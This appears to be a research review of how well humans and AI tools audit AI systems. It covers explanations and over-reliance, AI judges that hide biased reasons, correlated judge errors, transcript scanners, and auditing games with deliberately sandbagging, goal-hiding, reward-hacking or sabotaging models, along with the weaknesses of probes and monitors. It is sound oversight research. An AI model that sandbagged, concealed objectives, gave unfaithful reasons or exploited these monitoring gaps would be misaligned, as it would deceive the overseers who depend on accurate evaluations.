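Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement, but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told right from wrong about as well as people who saw both sides. People who saw both sides were mainly more reluctant to accept any answer. The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation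 (47%) and lowest among those who saw two-sided arguments (41%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for the seven-point gap between 54% and 47% in the table.

The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that an explanation persuaded people than that it helped them notice errors. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They seem to have taken a convincing trace as a sign that the answer was right, although some may have rated the trace only after making up their minds. People also rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it after the AI had answered.

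None of these studies tests persuasion directly. A direct test would require explanations of the same answer that differ only in persuasiveness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure persuasiveness as an outcome and seldom vary it to see how it affects decisions.

### Evidence instead of arguments

An AI can also show people the sources for its answer and leave the reasoning to them. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 online workers saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

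Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. They followed 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. People who saw no explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups). Explanations therefore partly replaced checking, but they did not significantly increase how often people accepted wrong verdicts.

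Participants who used the documents more often reported less trust in the AI (correlation −0.29), and those who used the explanations more often reported more trust (0.26). Both correlations are modest, and they don't show whether the trust or the use came first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking. Reading a document that contradicts the verdict could also lower trust. A tool designer therefore can't assume that adding evidence will make users more sceptical. The task may also have encouraged caution, because people could reject a verdict without supplying a better one.

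*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) separated evidence from argument more thoroughly. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an AI that checked sentences written by the company's Gemini models. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Ten groups of about 72 raters each then judged whether the sentences were accurate. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time.

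Raters without help were right on 71% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 62% of those it had misjudged. Raters who saw search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right on 79% and 64%. Only the first increase was significant. This was the only display that improved accuracy when the AI was right without detectably reducing it when the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

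In this experiment, arguments for two opposing verdicts neither helped nor harmed the raters. Unlike the participants in Palod and colleagues' study, these raters could search the web, so they may have needed the arguments less. The result still makes two-sided arguments look less promising than Palod and colleagues suggest.

Evidence probably works better partly because it can be right when the AI's verdict is wrong. An AI may find the quotation that settles a question and then misread it, and a rater who sees only the quotation can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues also used the method in a combined system that accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise took the majority view of raters who had seen the evidence. It was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help.

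### Conditions under which explanations helped

Explanations helped most when reviewers could check them against something other than the AI's own claims, such as the walls of a maze, the passage in a logic question or a quotation from a website. Two suggestions from the same AI don't provide such a check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, after showing them its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, which was about the AI's own accuracy. The gain was 17 points where the AI's suggestions were right and 5 points, not statistically significant, where they were wrong, so people mostly adopted good suggestions and seldom caught bad ones.

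Explanations also helped only when checking was easier than doing the task unaided, which depends on the reviewer as well as the explanation. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve it.

| Correct judgements of the AI's answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
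| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Argument for the answer | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who already knew the answer did best without an explanation, since they could check the AI's answer against their own. Everyone else did better with one. Two-sided arguments were best for people who might have solved the problem, and the full trace was slightly better for those who could not. Some of these groups are small, so the ranking of the explanations is less reliable than the difference between people who knew the answer and everyone else.

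Practice can have the same effect as prior knowledge. When Jain and colleagues later tested raters from the same pool, the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate than no help. A company that tests an explanation tool on new reviewers could therefore find a benefit that disappears as they gain experience.

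Reviewers also need a reason to make the effort. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A professional auditor has more at stake than an online worker, but may also have thousands of outputs to review and little time for each.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions on single cases and accept that explaining a model's reasoning may help with debugging it. Their test applies when an auditor reviews individual flags from an AI judge. Suppose the judge reports that a chatbot lied about sending an email. If the judge quotes the chatbot's claim and points to a log with no record of the email, the auditor can quickly check both. A paragraph on why the chatbot seemed dishonest gives the auditor much less to check.

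Some faults may not break down into parts that are easy to check. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, although both figures are based on a small number of questions. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions dealt with the subject of a conversation and missed whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

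## What happens to human judgement when AI agents do part of the audit?

In most of the experiments so far, an AI offered an answer and a person decided whether to accept it. Newer audit tools give more of the work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out steps of a task by themselves. The agents may choose what to test, judge the results and draft the report, while a person approves each step. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built such a tool and had the same people audit with and without it.

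### Auditing a shopping assistant

The tool, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, gives auditors three agents. The Scenario Generator proposes messages that might make the audited system misbehave, and auditors can send, edit or ignore them. The Detector reads the finished conversation, identifies the type of failure and the turn where it happened, and assigns a risk level. The Report Generator then drafts a three- or four-sentence report. Auditors can overrule the Detector and rewrite the draft before submitting it.

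The participants were 71 students from one university course, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system fail. They audited a shopping assistant that the researchers had built, looking for problems such as unsafe advice, invented product details and biased recommendations. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the agents first.

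| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Success rate, averaged over students | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successes, all messages together | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Turns rated high or critical | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with the agents, six had a lower one, and the other 35 had no success with or without them.

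Students also tried a wider range of approaches with the agents, averaging 3.3 kinds each compared with 2.5 without them. Some of the extra variety may come from sending 25% more messages. As a group, the students had tried every kind of approach even without help, but only two or three people had tried some of them. Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had. Six said the suggestions constrained them, for example because they began to write their own messages in the same style. That could matter in a large audit that relies on different people looking in different places.

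The suggestions can't directly explain the whole increase in success, because messages that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they weren't). Park and colleagues suggest that students had learned from the examples. But students also had the Detector and the Report Generator, which may have led them to count replies as failures that they would otherwise have passed. The researchers acknowledge that their success rate can't distinguish better attacks from a change in how students judged the replies.

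### Deference, and why it may not be over-reliance

The Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 turns. The students' final records matched the Detector's failure category on 264 of those turns (96%) and its severity rating on 222 (81%). Of 160 reports submitted with the Report Generator available, 150 were identical to its draft. One student said that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

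This is strong evidence of deference, but it doesn't prove over-reliance, because nobody independently checked which of the Detector's flags were wrong. If its category was wrong on 25 of the 275 turns, the students accepted at least 14 of those mistakes, since they disagreed with it on only 11 turns. If it was right on all 275, those 11 disagreements were the only errors. The students also didn't record a judgement before seeing the Detector's, so some may have reached the same conclusion without it. One student said it had caught safety failures they would have missed, while another complained that it "wanted to over report".

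The paper's figures suggest that some of the records were not carefully considered judgements. The Detector found a failure on 89% of turns, but only 16.5% of turns counted as successes. At least 213 turns therefore carried the Detector's category of failure without counting as successes, and at least 82 turns had a high or critical rating without counting as successes. The paper doesn't reconcile these numbers.

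The mismatch between ratings and successes may arise partly because they measure different things. The Detector looks for anything wrong in the conversation, whereas a success means that the student's attempt worked. If a student sought dangerous advice and the assistant refused but called another product "the safest on the market", the Detector could flag overconfidence even though the attack had failed. The Detector may also have raised many false alarms that students left in the record, and some students may have used the category to note what they were testing for. The mismatch also appeared without help, when students gave 35 turns a high or critical rating but had only 11 successes.

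The success rate has a further weakness. The researchers calculated it by having another language model, GPT-5.2, read each student's reflection and final report to determine whether the student thought the attack had worked. Unaided students wrote these texts themselves, but much of the text in the assisted condition came from the Report Generator. The rise from 4.4% to 16.5% may therefore partly reflect a difference between how students and a language model describe the same kind of reply. Experts could settle this by judging all the conversations without knowing which condition each came from, as Park and colleagues recommend.

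### What practitioners needed before acting

In a second study, four practitioners who evaluate or work with AI for an e-commerce company examined the students' results. A fourth agent had grouped the results on a dashboard by approach, type of failure and product. The practitioners could open each group to read the conversations. Where a student and the Detector disagreed, the dashboard showed both views.

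All four first wanted to know how often attacks had succeeded, where, and how badly. Their priorities then differed. One would escalate privacy, fairness and policy failures however rare they were, and another put severity before frequency. A third began with the most common failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the company had left out a moderation filter. The fourth wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the broad label "safety" covered.

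They also needed findings to be repeatable. A company that fixes a fault has to run the same attack again under the same conditions, so the record must contain the full exchange, not just a summary, and the reason for calling it a failure.

The practitioners wanted someone to audit the auditing agents. One said that the job was now "to manage the red teaming agents" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They asked when the Scenario Generator's approaches had last been updated, and worried that its suggestions would become repetitive or share the blind spots of the model under test. The worry about shared blind spots applies directly to this study, because the agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models. Park and colleagues add that repeated audits need a consistent way to measure failures. If failures fall from 50 to 30 between two audits, the company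 may have improved its product, or someone may have changed the Detector.

Four people connected with one company can't represent the profession. They also used a later version of the tool that supported longer conversations, a feature the 71 students had not tested.

### The standard behind an AI judge's verdict

Someone has to decide what standard an AI judge such as the Detector applies. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners do this with a tool called EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria for a model's outputs and writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

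The practitioners needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The model had to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Two practitioners first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they met a new kind of mistake. One practitioner twice gave an answer a bad mark just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

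Anyone reading a judge's verdict therefore needs to know which version of the standard the judge applied. Suppose a reviewer relaxes a rule after grading 40 of 100 transcripts and doesn't regrade those 40. The first 40 grades then follow a different rule from the last 60, and anyone who tests a judge against all 100 will mistake some effects of the rule change for the judge's errors. The same problem affects every measure of appropriate reliance that needs a known right answer.

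The short name of a criterion can also mislead. Two practitioners had a rule against hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the answer not to mention Nike, while the other wanted it to mention Nike without the symbol. EvalGen generated the same code for both, which only checked for the symbol, so it suited only the second practitioner.

Most of the practitioners reviewed their finished checks in a way that could reveal false alarms but not misses. Eight of the nine looked at the outputs that a check had marked as failing, and only one read all the results row by row. Misses can be the larger problem. In a separate test, the researchers used EvalGen to build checks for a model that extracted information from medical conversations. The checks wrongly failed only 10% of the good outputs, but they caught only a third of the 27 bad ones.

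The practitioners rated how well the checks matched their own grades at 3.8 on average on a seven-point scale, with answers ranging from 1 to 6. They found AI judges harder to trust than code, mainly because they could edit code more easily. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges probably follow instructions better, but people would still change their minds about what they want.

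### The reasons a judge gives

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons AI judges give describe how the judges decided. They asked six models to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. Each text had a made-up label, such as "written in 1950" or "written in 2025". The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much the models' choices changed and how often their explanations mentioned the labels.

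| Labels | Judge and texts | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old or new | GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Old or new | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Human or AI author | Gemma 3 27B, stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3 235B, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 3 | 46% |

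A 71-point shift could mean, for example, that the judge chose the first story 85% of the time when it was labelled new and 14% when it was labelled old. The stories didn't change, and none of the explanations mentioned the date.

The last row shows the opposite error. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels hardly affected its choices. A reader who searched the explanations for signs of bias would wrongly suspect ethnic bias and miss the large effect of education on its choices between stories. Gender labels had little effect on any of the six judges, and none of the judges' explanations mentioned those labels.

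Some of these results have innocent explanations. A judge might reasonably expect a science answer from 1950 to be out of date, although that wouldn't justify the effect on stories. A brief explanation may also leave out a minor reason. The judges include older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size of the shifts may be different in current models.

A judge's explanation can help a reviewer locate evidence, but it can't show that the verdict was fair. To find out whether an irrelevant feature influenced the judge, the reviewer has to change that feature and run the judge again, as Marioriyad and colleagues did.

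### Agreement among judges

Auditors often run several judges and put more trust in a verdict when most of them agree. That works well if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often they make the same ones. They used five openly available models, each with two styles of instruction, as ten judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

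effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The result describes how much information the ten votes contain about the judges' average error rate. It doesn't mean an auditor could replace the ten judges with three or four of them.

More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, although the models come from three different companies. By the same formula, the three count as 1.4 independent judges.

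If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, a verdict on which they agree is wrong less than 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, adding the second judge lowers the risk of error only from 8% to about 5%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted answers, which would make several good judges look wrong together. In a test on the ten weaker judges, such mistakes had little effect, but they could matter more for judges that are seldom wrong.

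Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each assess the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. On one type of task, Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such samples. In 28% of them, a test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not. On two other types of task, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

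A person who has already seen a judge's verdict does not give an independent one either. On the dashboard in Park and colleagues' second study, a practitioner would have seen the student and the Detector assign the same category to 264 of 275 flagged turns. This agreement may be little more than the Detector's classification recorded twice, though it looks like confirmation from two sources.

### AI critics and transcript scanners

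Researchers have also used AI to point out possible errors and left people to decide which are real. An influential early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained it to criticise code written by ChatGPT, partly using bugs that contractors had planted. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and contributed mainly by filtering out some of its false alarms.

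This division of labour depends on people being willing to reject the critic's output. In the later fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The students in Park and colleagues' study changed few of the Detector's findings. Reviewers in a study of transcript-analysis tools behaved quite differently.

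Such tools include Inspect Scout, which runs AI judges called scanners over a collection of transcripts, and Docent, which uses a language model to help users explore patterns in transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used Inspect Scout to look for faults in standard tests of AI agents. The faults included broken tools, ambiguous instructions, answers that an agent could guess, and answers left where an agent could find them. Five human reviewers then graded a sample of 742 results, which included transcripts the scanners had not flagged.

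The scanners running on GPT-5.4 had flagged 255 of these results. The reviewers found no clear fault in 162 of those, or 64%. Many false alarms came from missing context. For example, one test deliberately leaves software uninstalled so that the agent has to install it, and the scanners often reported this as a broken tool. The reviewers also found 18 clear faults among the 487 results the scanners had passed.

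The scanners nevertheless found real faults, including some that the researchers say their reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. In one test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, an agent was supposed to run an analysis and read a label off the resulting graph. The label was already in the program that drew the graph, so the agent could answer without running anything.

Several things could explain why these reviewers rejected most flags while the students changed few. The reviewers could consult each test's code and documentation and discussed ambiguous cases as a group. The students had 12 minutes for the whole task. The Detector may also have been right more often than these scanners, but nobody can check that without independent labels.

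The reviewers could see the scanner's output while grading, so their grades are not fully independent. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding it. This guide, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and elsewhere, also advises reading a varied sample of transcripts before building a scanner, including suspiciously short successes, where the agent may have found a shortcut. In the guide's own example, the researchers searched for refusals with the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and learned from reading transcripts that models often refused in other words.

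Scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so the guide recommends making them cite the relevant passage. It also advises sampling unflagged transcripts to find cases the scanner missed.

The number of transcripts to check depends on how many faults the checker overlooks. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out, with 95% confidence, that 5% or more contain a fault. A person who notices 80% of faults needs about 75, because the chance of finding nothing would otherwise be small:

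(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05

A scanner that detects half of the faults needs about 120. The GPT-5.4 scanner for ambiguous answer formats detected an estimated 25% of them, so it would need about 240. Readers can conclude little from a clean result unless they know what share of faults the scanner detects.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts a long run on a timeline and links every label to the part of the transcript it came from. The paper demonstrates the tool on an agent that wrote a machine learning paper, with help from other agents, in a run of about 13 million tokens (pieces of text). An AI judge assigned one main research activity to each of the lead agent's 580 outputs, and labelled only two as forming hypotheses. A reviewer can open those two in seconds, but would still have to read outputs with other labels to find out whether the judge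 missed any. The judge labelled every output five times and gave the same answer each time for 82% of outputs, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that consistent labels can still be wrong.

None of these studies of transcript tools compares reviewers who have the tool with reviewers who don't. Mohl and colleagues tested the scanners against people, and Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated their tool on a single run. The advice to cite passages and link labels to the source makes sense, since people catch more errors when checking is quick. But researchers have yet to measure how much these citations and links help someone reviewing thousands of pages of an agent's work.

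## How well do specialist teams judge a model with advanced audit tools?

An auditing game lets researchers score auditors' verdicts on whole models. The organisers prepare one or more models with a hidden property, which serves as a seeded error in the model itself. A team that doesn't know what the organisers did investigates for a fixed time and gives a verdict, which the organisers compare with the truth.

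*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an early game at the AI company Anthropic in which four teams audited a model. According to Anthropic, the model secretly aimed to get high scores from the program that graded its answers during training. Three of the teams discovered this aim. The game included no model without a secret aim, so it could not be used to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

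### Five models and 160 hours

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models. The organisers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could, so a model that sandbagged on tests of dangerous abilities would look safer than it is.

The auditors were three or four specialists, though the paper's credits list five, all from the Institute. They received five models, each model's results on several tests, and a weaker reference model that they knew was benign. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, with evidence that a referee found clear enough. In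 a second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models. Nobody told them their results between the phases.

| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Probability of sandbagging, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
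| **Models classified correctly** | | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| **Brier score (calculated here)** | | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Answering 50% every time would have earned a better Brier score, 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning thresholds, and seven of the ten are between 91% and 96%. But if the team's real belief in phase one was only 75% wherever it stated more than 90%, its score would still have been 0.46, so exaggeration explains only part of the poor result.

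An earlier team had done much better in an easier trial game, with five other models and 40 hours. It put the probability of sandbagging at 15%, 15% and 30% for the three benign models, and at 91% and 49% for the two sandbagging models, for a Brier score of 0.08. One sandbagging model had made errors that looked deliberate, such as leaving out the last row of a table. The trial's benign models were ordinary, whereas two of those in the final game had odd but harmless habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The two teams also shared only one member, which may explain some of the difference.

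### How the team weighed conflicting evidence

The team based most of its phase-one verdicts on prompting. It added 16 texts to the models' instructions and looked for surprising improvements, expecting a model that was holding back to improve most. Some of the texts, such as psalms or orders to do badly, shouldn't have helped an honest model. But benign models sometimes improved with them too, and Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model.

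Maple's success rate at noughts and crosses rose from 5% to 48% after the team showed it a successful game. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging and missed a simple explanation. The opponent always played the same way, so any model could win by copying the moves in the example.

Transcripts were just as easy to misread. Baobab answered 49.9% of a set of science questions correctly, and an AI agent that compared transcripts for the team suggested that Baobab had aimed for a score that was "neither suspiciously weak nor strong". But almost any score could be interpreted as deliberate in this way.

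The team gave its highest probability to Yew, which was a copy of the benign reference model with inactive layers added to make it bigger. The two models performed about equally well. But the team expected the models under test to be more capable than the reference model, so it was suspicious of Yew's ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed.

Even the one correct verdict was partly luck. Oak sandbagged only on a set of computer-security puzzles, and the team put the probability that it was sandbagging there at 75%. The team was more confident (92%) that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning questions, where it wasn't.

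### Why the team distrusted its probes

The best evidence against Cedar came from deception probes, which the team had trained on each model's activations while the model played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and more consistently high than any other model's. The team noticed this but gave it little weight, and wrote in its report, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

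Taylor and colleagues attribute this distrust to problems of legibility, calibration and validation. Legibility was a problem because a probe gives a score without a reason, and the team couldn't be sure what the probes had learned to detect. The researchers later concluded that looking more closely at which words set off the probes could have made the team more confident, but probably wouldn't have produced indisputable evidence.

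Calibration here means deciding what counts as a normal score. The team compared each model's scores with its scores on a few everyday exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. By this standard Maple looked deceptive, which made the team more suspicious of it. Maple no longer looked deceptive when the researchers later calibrated with a larger and more varied set of conversations.

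To validate the probes, the team told the models to underperform and checked whether the probe scores rose as performance fell. Oak's scores didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored its probe. But a probe that passes this check may still miss a model that underperforms without being told to. The team also had no material on which it could be sure a model was being honest.

Another problem was that Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives set off its probe. The team could see this happening but could not remove the effect to find out what remained.

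In hindsight, the team relied too little on Cedar's probe. The team's caution was reasonable, since the same method had pointed to Maple and failed on Oak. Its heavier reliance on prompting is harder to justify, because the team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

### What the extra methods changed

The most useful new method in phase two was to train a model on one correct worked answer from a test and measure how much its accuracy on that test improved. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The method also helped to clear Maple. But Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The benign reference model had gained just as much on another test, so a gain of this size doesn't prove sandbagging.

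The team didn't have time to train Oak on the security puzzles, the only test on which Oak held back. Instead, the team trained Oak on two other tests and saw no improvement on the puzzles. It took this as evidence that Oak wasn't holding back, although this check couldn't detect the problem, and lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was holding back from 93% to 49%. When the researchers later trained Oak on a puzzle, Oak's accuracy rose by about 35 points. The team never trained Yew and left its estimate for that model at 95%.

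### One team and ten models

Taylor and colleagues describe the team's predictions as worse than chance, but five models are too few to establish that. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. The exercise had only ten models, including the trial. The researchers say they can't estimate how often auditors would succeed, and they can't repeat the game with the same people because those people now know the answers.

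The organisers also chose benign models that would look suspicious, so the false-alarm rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary models. Real sandbagging could be easier to detect than in the game if a model writes about its plans, or harder if it resists the auditors' methods.

The organisers' label of Maple as benign may be wrong. In one of Maple's 3,200 transcripts of noughts and crosses, the team's software found the model speaking as a character who threatened to break out of a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down his captor. The organisers hadn't known about this and accept that Maple may not be benign.

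In another blind game, which Anthropic set up in 2026, one person working with an automated auditor examined three models that sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two benign ones. The sabotaging models made no special effort to avoid detection, so this was an easier test than the final game. The person and the auditor gave joint verdicts, which don't show how much the person contributed.

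### Good tools that didn't help an AI investigator

Unlike human teams, AI investigators can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and doesn't disclose it when asked. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

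| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by the investigator | about 35% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 suspicious conversations from an automated test | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

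Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They checked whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the behaviour or was enough for a model to guess it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it.

- **The investigator didn't use the tool enough.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool, the investigator never tried it. It did much better when a second AI supplied the variety.
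- **The tool distracted it.** Investigators with the conversation summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.
- **It couldn't turn the evidence into the right guess.** One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. A tool that labels parts of a model's activations pointed to competitive programming, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check for cheating.

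This is only indirect evidence about human auditors. The human team in the sandbagging game had some similar difficulties. It made little use of the signal from Cedar's probe and followed misleading results from prompting. But people may fail for different reasons, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable AI investigators to need less help with their tools.

How much a tool helped also depended on the model under investigation. Averaged across the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

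AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all of its models have a hidden behaviour and it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of false alarms in which an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary model with no planted behaviour. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor reached the correct conclusion, that nothing was hidden, in only 8% of trials. It typically reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement. With two other sets of instructions, it was right about half the time. Like the human team, this auditor tended to find something suspicious in a model with no hidden behaviour.

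### Scoring a tool by the predictions it improves

Researchers planted the faults in the models used in these games. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanation tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. They reasoned that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt changed.

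In one example, a short program used the names "max" and "min" in a misleading way. In 26 of 30 answers, Google's model Gemma misdescribed the range of numbers the program could produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which confirmed the claim that renaming them would change Gemma's behaviour.

The researchers collected 1,294 such claims about Gemma, roughly half true. They asked other AI models to read the conversation and estimate the probability that each claim was true, either without a tool or with one they could use up to five times. The table shows how often these models gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, where 0.5 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect.

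| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Answers to questions about Gemma's activations | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Written descriptions of the activations | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Labelled components of the activations | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Written descriptions, for example, mostly made Opus more sceptical without helping it tell true claims from false ones. With the descriptions, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "this edit would have no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

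One reason is that the descriptions rarely connected a cause to an effect. They usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly stated a causal link for only three of the 479 true claims checked.

The descriptions could also suggest the wrong cause. In one case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" for a user who hadn't named one, copying the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly leaned toward predicting that the change would matter.

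Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who can run the model could edit the prompt and see these results instead of predicting them. Their test stands in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated. The predictors were AI models, so people might use the same tools better or worse.

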